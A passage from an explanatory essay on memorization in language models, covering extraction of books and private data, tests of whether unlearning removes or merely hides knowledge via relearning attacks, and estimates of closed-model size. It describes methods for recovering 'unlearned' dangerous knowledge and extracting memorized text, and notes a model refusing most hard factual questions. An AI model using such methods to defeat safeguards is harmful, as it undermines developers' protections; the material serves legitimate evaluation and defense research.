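Another of Carlini's comparisons shows that size alone predicts extraction poorly. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model, despite being more than 500 times as large. Deduplication may not fully explain the difference, because the two collections also differed in content.

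How well a model memorizes a text also depends on how much other data it is trained on. *Hubble* inserted the same texts into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained models of the same sizes on each. For a given number of copies, models trained on the smaller collection memorized a text better. Their capacity was the same as that of the models trained on the larger collection, but the text made up a larger share of their training data.

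### From missing bits to attempts

An extraction test that always takes the most probable token can fail because of a single wrong token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The model continued a training passage correctly for 36 tokens, but then ranked the right token second, and the rest of its output diverged from the passage. Many commercial systems instead choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. With that method, Pythia 12B produced the full 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time.

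If a passage has probability p of appearing in one attempt, the number of attempts needed to see it at least once with probability q is

n = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

If p is 16.2%, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of extracting the text at least once. An investigator with access to the model can calculate p from its token probabilities, without generating any text.

A passage that the model still needs b bits to encode takes about 2^b attempts on average to reproduce, so every additional bit the model stores halves the number. For a 50-token passage that would take 125 bits to encode unseen:

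| Bits stored | Bits missing | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 4 × 10^37 |
| 62 | 63 | 9 × 10^18 |
| 105 | 20 | 1 million |
| 115 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 122 | 3 | 8 |

A total in bits is a poor guide to extraction, mainly because a model can hold half the information in a passage and still never reproduce it in practice. The same 125 bits could let a model reproduce one passage perfectly, or could be spread across 125 passages at one bit each, too little to reproduce any of them.

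Requiring an exact match also misses copies with trivial differences. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) examines a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that one model reproduced exactly with a probability of 14%. The probability of producing either the exact passage or one of two slightly different versions was 36%. For OLMo 2 32B, a larger relative of the OLMo model discussed earlier, including near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

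### Whole books in open models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied the probability measure to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers started a new test every ten characters in each book, prompting the model with 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would generate the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which means the model lacked at most 10 bits of the information needed to specify the passage.

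Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. The figures for individual books were very different from this average. The table shows how much of two books the researchers could extract with a stricter cutoff of 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
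|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The Harry Potter figure for Llama 3.1 70B rises to about 96% with the 0.1% cutoff. The researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book from the first few words of its opening chapter. Most of the 200 books had figures closer to that of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

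Models of similar size also differ greatly in how much of the same book they memorize. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 5.8% for a Qwen model with 72 billion. All three had room for the book, since a novel takes up about 250,000 bits, or about a millionth of what a 70-billion-parameter model can hold. The difference must come from training, perhaps from how many copies and quotations of the book each developer's data contained, or how often the model was trained on them. The developers of the DeepSeek and Qwen models haven't said whether they used Books3.

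Some of the low figures are low because the prompts were short. The share of *Beloved* that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, though the share for other books barely changed.

The researchers also tested the Llama models on books published after the models were trained, and ran the test on a model trained without whole copyrighted books. Almost no text passed except copyright notices and famous quotations, which had probably appeared elsewhere in the models' training data. The high figures are therefore good evidence of memorization.

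### Memorized but out of reach

The 0.1% cutoff misses a great deal of stored text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for each book using a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training. They removed quotations of older texts from the newer book and found the remaining passage to which the model gave the highest probability. They counted a passage from the older book as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than that passage.

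For Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was between 10^−27 and 10^−21, depending on the pair of books. Even the most predictable unseen 50-token passage therefore took 70 to 90 bits to encode, or 1.4 to 1.8 bits per token. Given these figures, an average of 2.5 bits per token is plausible for a whole unseen novel.

By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But passages with a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3% of the book. If a passage has a 10^−21 probability of appearing on each attempt, someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage "extractable" only if it passes both tests. This seems sensible, because a passage the model almost never produces poses a very different risk from one it produces on request.

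Short matches are weak evidence of extraction. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also for up to 1.84% of passages from articles written later. So up to about a quarter of the apparent extraction was just good prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Cooper and colleagues criticize Morris and colleagues for treating extraction as unreliable evidence of memorization, and argue that near-copies of "unseen" text may have been in the training data. But both groups think that reproducing a text proves little unless the model does so better than it could have without training on it. Morris and colleagues estimate that baseline with a reference model, while Cooper and colleagues use unseen text.

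### Commercial models

Outsiders can usually see only the text that a commercial system produces. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering book text from some of these systems, though not in every case. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) considers it well established that some commercial models memorize enormous amounts of copyrighted text, even if that text is a small share of their training data.

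Failing to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that commercial systems process prompts and filter outputs, so a user may never see text that the model has memorized.

Claims can also overstate how much text can be extracted. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a widely discussed 2026 paper, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of some books. Cooper argues that this measurement is invalid. It counts any match of five consecutive words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts may also have revealed some of the wording, and the study did not run the same test on books the models hadn't seen. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, are genuine.

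The bit counts support the objection to short matches. At 2.5 bits per token, five words contain about 17 bits, so a given phrase has roughly a 1 in 120,000 chance of appearing at a given point. According to Cooper, the method generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so many common phrases will match by luck. A 50-token passage contains 125 bits, which makes it too improbable to match this way.

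### Privacy and copyright

Capacity can rule out extracting a whole text when a network is very small. An adapter with 38,000 parameters, at about 3 bits each, holds about 115,000 bits, less than half of a 250,000-bit novel. A large model's capacity still limits the total that could leak, but almost any single document would fit within that limit.

Copyright cases usually concern particular works. A defendant could correctly say that a model has room for only 0.002 bits per training token, and a plaintiff could correctly reply that it reproduces Harry Potter, but neither fact shows whether the model has memorized another author's book. This is one reason *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* argues that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorization.

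Courts disagree on whether a model can itself be a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper describe a Munich ruling of November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, and a British ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. They expect courts to find a copy in a model only where extracting the work is straightforward. If so, the number of bits still needed to reproduce the work would matter more than the number stored. A figure in bits would not settle a case by itself, because it doesn't distinguish original expression from a copyright notice.

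Memorizing even a few bits can compromise someone's privacy. A random ten-digit phone number contains 33 bits, so an 8-billion-parameter model has room for more than 800 million of them. A phone number is far too short for the 50-token rule, but its code length is easy to interpret because nobody can predict random digits from general knowledge.

The risk of extraction can grow quickly with repeated exposure. Tan and colleagues hid eight-digit numbers in an adapter's training data, and the bits still missing on average correspond to roughly 4 million guesses after 3 exposures, 180 after 12 and 6 after 48. Hayes and colleagues note in their work on probabilistic extraction that an attacker may be able to check each guess elsewhere. Even a number the model outputs only once in hundreds of attempts may therefore not be safe.

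A developer can calculate such figures for any document in its training data and compare them with figures for similar documents that it left out. Outsiders who see only a system's output have to estimate a passage's probability by prompting the system repeatedly. If a thousand attempts fail, they can conclude that the passage is unlikely to appear with that prompt, but they can't tell whether the model is missing 20 bits of it or has never seen it.

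## Does unlearning remove stored bits?

Developers sometimes find private or dangerous material in a model they have already trained. Training a new model without it is usually too expensive, so they may try unlearning, which changes the existing model. Unlearning can easily stop a model from answering certain questions, but the information may be gone or the model may still hold it.

### Hiding and removing

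Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain the difference with a question that has two plausible answers: does the World Health Organization date from 1948 or 1949? Suppose a model gives the right answer, 1948, a probability of 99%. Its code length for the answer is then 0.01 bits. If unlearning lowers the probability to 50%, the code length rises to 1 bit, and the model's reply no longer reveals anything. Deeb and Roger count the information as removed only if

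I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained parameters and U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning. This means that, apart from random variation in training, the parameters would have come out the same if the right answer had been 1949.

A long code is not enough to show that unlearning has removed the stored bits. If the developer continues until the model gives 1948 a probability of only 1%, the code length rises to 6.6 bits. But an examiner who knows that training pushed the model away from the truth can choose the opposite of its answer and be right 99% of the time. The reply therefore still conveys 0.92 bits, as much as it did before unlearning.

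Ideally, an examiner should learn no more about the removed data from the model after unlearning than from a model trained without them. This means zero bits only for facts that nobody could guess. For example, a model that never saw the WHO's founding date could still work out that the WHO, as a United Nations agency, is younger than the United Nations.

*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) shows that mutual information also limits how reliably an examiner can detect the influence of the removed data. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) estimated this kind of information for models fine-tuned on profiles of invented authors. They trained simple classifiers to judge from a model's internal activity whether an item belonged to the removed set. The answer carries at most 1 bit per item. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.41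 bits remained after gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely. Only 0.08 bits remained after RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on that text. A model retrained from scratch without the data had 0.002 bits. If these were all the bits available and half the items came from the removed set, an examiner could be right at most 86% of the time after gradient ascent, 67% after RMU and 53% after retraining.

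These estimates are rough. By the paper's definitions, the bits removed and the bits remaining should add up to the bits in the original model, whatever the unlearning method, but the sums for the Llama model range from 0.63 to 0.89. The classifiers can also miss information that doesn't show in the activity they examine. Deeb and Roger note that such classifiers found little in models treated with RMU, even though suitable prompts could still extract the knowledge.

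Even a perfect match in outputs doesn't prove removal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A network that started from random parameters and copied the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies differed only in their starting parameters, so the faster one must have kept something useful for Korean in its parameters.

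### Retraining on some of the facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test to look for hidden facts without teaching them to the model again. They split the facts into five groups, applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that learning when *Pac-Man* came out gives no clue to when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If the model gets better at the fifth group, it can't have learned those answers from the retraining, so the retraining must have undone whatever kept the model from giving them.

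They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using groups of 157 facts. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the original training data, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Accuracy often came back even when unlearning had seriously damaged the model's other knowledge.

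The questions had four options, so a recovery rate of 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model gets 70% right, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 36%. In that case, correcting for guessing lowers the 88% to 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The results were different for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model themselves. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but after the other two methods, the retrained model got fewer than 35% of the questions right. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% at best after the same retraining, so the test found little or nothing left. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that experiments on newly taught facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

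To check that the test could find hidden facts, the researchers built a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays was still 82%. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they were only hidden.

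### Counting the bits

The logic of the test can be written as a sum. Let V be the facts in the test, T the facts used for retraining and U the model after unlearning. Whatever the retrained model reveals about V must come from U and T, which together contain

I(V; U, T) = I(V; T) + I(V; U | T)

The first term is what the retraining facts reveal about the test facts, which is zero if they are independent. Any knowledge that returns must then come from the second term, the information in the parameters. (The parameters might reveal V only to someone who also knows T, like the memory that two lockers have the same code. That would still be stored information about the removed facts.)

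A broader version of the argument works without a separate test group. If retraining restores more bits than it supplies, the difference must already have been in the model. Suppose a model could once produce 1,000 independent facts of 10 bits each, but can produce none of them after unlearning. Retraining on 50 of the facts supplies at most 500 bits. If the model can then produce 900 of the facts, or 9,000 bits, at least 8,500 of those bits must have been in its parameters before retraining.

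Deeb and Roger's experiment doesn't meet this condition. Their retraining used 628 four-option questions, whose answers contain up to 1,256 bits, while the 157 test questions can measure at most 314 bits. Their result is still convincing because the facts are independent of each other.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures what training supplies. It adds up the code length of each training answer just before the model learns from it, then subtracts the code length the final model would need for the same number of new answers. If 100 training answers take 400 bits and the final model needs 1 bit for each new answer, the result is 300 bits. For random facts, the result averages about zero, because learning some of them doesn't help with the rest. A clearly positive result on random facts would therefore suggest that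 the model already held them.

The argument can fail when facts share structure. Suppose a single rule determines the answers to 1,000 questions, and a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely. One example with a 10-bit answer could be enough to identify the rule. Adding up the model's gains on each question would then give 10,000 bits, but the answers contain only 10 bits in total because the rule determines them all. Donoway and colleagues make a similar point about how much a single example can settle. Real facts usually share less structure than these answers but more than random birthdays.

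Better guessing can also look like recovered knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on one widely used set of four-option biology questions. During retraining, a model could learn this habit, the expected format of the answers, or facts stated in the questions, so an accurate count has to include everything in the retraining text.

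Very small changes can bring out abilities that a model didn't show before. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can bring out much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the missing performance. Tan and colleagues measured 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter for adapters, and at that rate 100 parameters would hold at most 340 bits. Most of what these models needed was probably already in them. But an ability is more like a rule than a list of facts, so nobody can measure how many bits it contains by adding up correct answers.

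### Newer methods

Many unlearning methods from 2025 still fail tests of this kind. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on harmless, unrelated material brought back the target knowledge in most models. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) found that most methods lost much of their effect after one pass of retraining on similar but different material, though its own method remained effective after five passes.

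The best recent methods do far better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues repeated Deeb and Roger's test on the dates of twentieth-century events in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). The original model answered 68.4% of the four-option questions correctly, which is about 0.60 bits per question if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for the scores after retraining.

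| Unlearning method | Correct after unlearning | Correct after retraining on other dates | Bits shown per question after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 0.49 |
| RMU, with one filter | 30.7% | 37.4% | 0.05 |
| RMU, with both filters | 31.7% | 33.7% | 0.03 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 0.23 |
| MLP Breaking, with one filter | 32.7% | 39.4% | 0.07 |
| MLP Breaking, with both filters | 25.9% | 30.9% | 0.01 |

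MLP Breaking changes the outputs of the network's feed-forward parts. The two filters steer unlearning away from patterns of internal activity that many texts share. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) introduced the first filter, which removes these patterns from each change to the parameters. Xiao and colleagues added the second, which also removes them from the training objective.

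After unlearning alone, RMU seemed to work about equally well with or without the filters. Retraining showed that, without the filters, RMU had hidden nearly all the dates rather than removed them. With both filters, RMU lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65.1% to 57.2%, while MLP Breaking lowered it only to 63.8%. Its 30.9% after retraining is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but another method might still find some of the dates.

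Success can also depend on which facts are tested and how. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers retrained a model on two of five topics it had unlearned. The model then correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics, and 9 of 60 after longer retraining. In a separate test of another method, designed to resist harmless retraining, the model's score rose back to 58%.

*UNO* (2025) shows why these experiments need a comparison with a model that never had the data. It tested image generators that had unlearned one category of picture. After brief retraining, models that had unlearned a handwritten digit produced it less often than a model that had never seen it. Models that had unlearned a feature of photographed faces produced it more often than one that had never seen it, which suggests that some information remained. A model can't hold less than no information about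 a digit, so unlearning must have made the digit harder to learn again.

### Never storing the material

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents related to dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8% to 9% of the collection. The other version used a classifier to restore some of the harmless documents during the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

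The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They did no better than chance when judging possible answers about the filtered subject one at a time. They resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens about the subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on ordinary text quickly undid a safeguard added to an unfiltered model, but had no effect on the filtered ones. The accounting argument predicts this difference, because ordinary text supplies almost no bits about the subject and the filtered models had few to uncover.

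Filtering cannot stop a model from learning the material later. At 2.5 bits per token, 300 million tokens contain 750 million bits, and a model of this size could store at least 14 billion bits. With that much relevant text, any improvement could come from the retraining, so the accounting argument no longer applies. The filtered models could also use information about the subject if the prompt included it.

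Filtering seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for removing general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suggest that a model can become toxic without any precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small share of the documents. Their own evidence covers one subject and fairly small models, which they tested mainly with multiple-choice questions.

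Lee and colleagues found a possible compromise for existing models. They applied ordinary unlearning, then trained a new network to copy the changed model's outputs. The new network mostly did not pick up knowledge that the changed model no longer showed. A version that needs less computing power starts from a partly randomized copy of the changed model. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing power. These results come from small models and simple tasks, and the method has not yet done as well on more realistic material.

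### Relearning in people

People can also keep traces of things they seem to have forgotten, as Ebbinghaus found when he relearned his syllables. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of Richard Atkinson, a coauthor who had learned fixed sequences of adjectives for experiments in 1954. Sixty-seven years later, he learned two lists made from the same words. Half of each list was in the original order and half was scrambled.

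Over 15 trials, Atkinson correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. He did not know how the lists were made and did not notice that any of the words came from his old experiments. The scrambled half served as a control, because familiarity with the words alone would have helped equally with both halves.

Atkinson was relearning the same material, so his case resembles the Korean experiment more than Deeb and Roger's test. Each trial showed him the correct order again, so we can't tell from his answers alone how much he had kept. Only the difference between the halves, which can't be converted into a reliable number of bits, suggests an old memory trace.

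With one person and two short lists, the difference could be chance, and Maxcey and colleagues chose not to report any statistics. If it is real, some information about word order can last 67 years without the person being aware of it. That would not mean that all memories last, or even that most of that list did. Their second case is another author, Denis Cousineau, who returned to a visual search task after 22 years without practice. He started at about the speed he had reached in his twelfth session. But he still recognized the shapes and had seen them occasionally during those years, so this is better evidence of a lasting skill than of a hidden memory.

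### Capacity or overlap

A model's total capacity is a poor guide to how hard it is to remove a piece of information from it. Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on birthdays and historical dates in the same kind of model, with the same capacity, but two of the methods came close to removing the birthdays and left most of the dates. Lack of space doesn't explain whether the dates stay or go, because the 785 dates in a full set contain at most 1,570 bits when the test offers four options, while an 8-billion-parameter model could hold up to 29 billion.

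Overlap between facts explains more. Sondej and Yang calculated the change to the parameters that would make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France. Judging by how similar the changes for the two facts are, the same change would weaken the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. The model can therefore become less likely to say "Paris" because it has lost part of what it uses for capitals in general. Retraining on other capitals then repairs the shared part, which makes the model more likely to say "Paris" again.

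In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that retraining mostly undid the forgetting that happened after the model's loss on other text had risen by 0.1%, but not the forgetting that happened before. This suggests that methods that cause little damage elsewhere are more likely to have changed something specific to the target facts.

Xiao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why shared patterns return first. In their simplified model, retraining for time t restores a share

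1 − e^(−cvt)

of the change along a given pattern of activity, where v is how much the pattern varies across texts and c is a constant. If a widely shared pattern varies 100 times as much as a specific one, retraining that restores 90% of the first restores only 2.3% of the second. Their experiments support this. When they excluded the strongest shared patterns from unlearning, less knowledge came back than when they excluded the same number of weaker or random ones.

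By this account, a random phone number should be easier to remove than a scientific subject, because little else in the model depends on its digits. But RMU left even random birthdays recoverable, so this is only a tendency. A larger model might have room to store facts more separately, which would make them easier to remove, but these experiments don't test that.

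## Can knowledge capacity predict a model's size and abilities?

Landauer estimated that an adult remembers only about a billion bits. In 1988, Merkle argued in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that, if so, engineers could build a device with human skills "with little more hardware than we now have", provided they knew how to organize it.

Language models could store a billion bits by 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, but GPT-2 did not have the skills of an adult. Running a model also takes processing power as well as storage. A model with 500 million parameters needs about a billion arithmetic operations for every token it writes, which would have taken a desktop computer from 1988 many minutes.

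Merkle's proviso about organization turned out to matter most. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the strongest models by a year or less on several benchmarks. Modest hardware can therefore do far more than it could in 2019, mainly because developers learned to train models better. One could fairly infer from Landauer's small figure that storage would not be the obstacle, but not how hard the other problems would be.

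Researchers have since tried a narrower inference, from what a model knows to how many parameters it has.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts. In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, proposed estimating them from how well models recall obscure facts. His paper, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tests models on facts they have to store because they cannot work them out. For example, if a museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, identifying the right year takes about 9 bits of information, which a model cannot get by reasoning.

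The test has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but about 82% of those were easy whatever difficulty Li requested, since a model can only write questions about facts it has learned. Most of the harder questions came from Wikidata (557) and from records of computer scientists (345). To answer a question about a scientist, the model being tested has to name the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author, with half a point for the subfield alone.

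Six "landmark" models set the difficulty levels. Five are open models with 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question belongs to the third level, for example, if the 32-billion model answers it correctly and the 7.6-billion model doesn't. The seventh level contains questions that all six missed. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one missed, about 15% of the total. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven levels.

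The current version of the paper fits a line to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy ≈ 24% + 15.9% × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A model with 1 billion parameters should score about 24%, one with 100 billion about 56%, and one with a trillion about 72%. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

Much of this slope follows from how Li chose the questions. The smallest landmark should answer one of the seven levels, or 14%, and the trillion-parameter landmark should answer five, or 71%. That is a gain of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or 17 points for each tenfold increase. The straight line is therefore weak evidence about how facts are distributed in the world. The more informative result is that models from 19 developers, most of which had no part in choosing the questions, fall close to the line.

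Li estimates a closed model's size from its accuracy, using the line fitted to open models. Small errors in accuracy lead to large errors in size, because 5 extra points of accuracy double the estimate. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Some were much further off. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but was predicted to have 18 billion, and NVIDIA's Nemotron has 70 billion but was predicted to have 490 billion.

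The paper describes factual recall as a lower bound on size, since storing facts takes parameters. But 1,400 facts of 9 bits each would fit in about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Recalling these facts indicates a model's size only because the model presumably knows a vast number of equally obscure ones, which nobody has counted. The method calibrates against known models and does not use the number of bits per parameter.

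### Estimates that differ by trillions

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two problems.

One error was in the scoring. The first version subtracted points for wrong answers, so a model that guessed often could score below zero on a difficult level. The paper stated that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more on hard questions. It also flattened the line relating accuracy to size, so the same difference in accuracy corresponded to a larger difference in size. Ten more points of accuracy implied 4.8 times as many parameters with the error and 2.3 times as many without it.

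The other problem was that some questions were faulty. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about scientists, who often share a name with someone else. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They do not believe that estimate either, and offer it as evidence that the method depends too heavily on such choices.

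Li replied with estimates from ten combinations of scoring rule and comparison models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Li conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models. Li had chosen the scoring rule that best fitted the open models, but Sturb and LawrenceC tried a smaller penalty that fitted them even better and gave estimates for closed models that seemed too low to them. A good fit to models of known size evidently isn't enough to determine the size of the largest closed ones, partly because so few open models have a trillion parameters or more.

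The revised paper uses no penalty, leaves out 89 ambiguous questions and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters. The estimate's 90% range, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, accounts for the scatter of the open models around the line but not for the choice of scoring rule.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, took the opposite approach by testing models on 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, that should appear many times in almost every developer's training data. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and counted how often it supplied the next word. An index built from these scores predicted the sizes of 19 ordinary models with an R² of 0.95, and every prediction for a left-out model was within a factor of two of the actual size.

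The method works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It underestimated the size of 15 of the 16 such models with known sizes. Nikolić therefore gives only lower bounds for closed models, using either half the estimate or the size of the largest ordinary model that the closed one clearly beats, whichever is higher. For the 16 models with known sizes, all the lower bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

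| Closed model | *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, revised | 90% range | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.68–6.9 trillion | 0.11 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.50–5.1 trillion | 0.43 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.33–3.4 trillion | 0.11 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 trillion | 0.24–2.5 trillion | 0.41 trillion |

The two methods rank the models differently, although their estimates don't contradict each other, since a lower bound allows any larger size. Before halving, Nikolić's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was seven times the one for GPT-4.1, whereas Li's estimate is larger for GPT-4.1 than for Claude Opus 4.6. At least one of the tests must be affected by something besides size, such as a developer's choice of training data or its efforts to stop a model from reciting books.

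### Refusals, experts and training data

Refusals can greatly distort the size estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which on the fitted line makes the newer model appear 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions on the fifth level, compared with 15% for the older model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* counts a refusal as ignorance, so its estimates for models that refuse often are probably too low. Refusals probably also explain why the estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 0.24 trillion for version 4.8.

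For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted Li's scores better than the number used per token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found for invented biographies. But the gap in R² makes the difference look larger than it is. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of these models use between 10 and 40 billion parameters per token, which leaves little variation for a fitted line to explain. The typical error in predicted size was only slightly smaller for the total, at a factor of 1.49 against 1.69.

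A model's training data can also make it look larger or smaller than it is. Recall seems to depend more on how often a text states the particular fact than on how famous its subject is. Among well-known places and institutions, the models in Li's study recalled the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Founding years were easier to recall for journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, and harder for towns. Li's explanation is that citations repeat a journal's details, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of one article. Training on more academic text would probably raise a model's score, and therefore its estimated size, even if its number of parameters stayed the same.

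The calibration may also become outdated. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that training on the rarest facts is worthwhile for developers. If developers stop doing so, the calibration will underestimate the size of newer models.

### Why common facts come first

If capacity is limited and some facts are more common than others, theory can predict which ones a model will learn. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, start from the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the shortest code for some data X that any model of limited complexity can achieve:

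h(C) = the minimum of −log₂ P_M(X) over all models M with K(M) ≤ C

K(M) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model, and C is the number of bits allowed for it. When C is small, the best use of the bits is to store grammar, because grammar shortens the code for every sentence. As C grows, the model can also store common facts, and then rarer ones. Beyond that, extra bits can only record random variation in wording.

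No program can compute this function, so Pan and colleagues analyse a simplified source of text, the Syntax-Knowledge model, which combines a fixed grammar with a growing stock of facts. Each new sentence either repeats an earlier fact or introduces a new one, and facts that have appeared more often are more likely to be repeated. The frequencies of the facts therefore follow a power law, with the frequency of the kth most common fact proportional to k^(−1/α) for some α between 0 and 1.

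As the amount of training text grows, the upper bound on avoidable code length per sentence falls faster for grammar than for facts. Apart from logarithmic terms, the bound shrinks as 1/N for grammar and 1/N^(1−α) for facts, where N is the number of sentences. If α is one half, 100 times as much text reduces the bound 100-fold for grammar but only 10-fold for facts.

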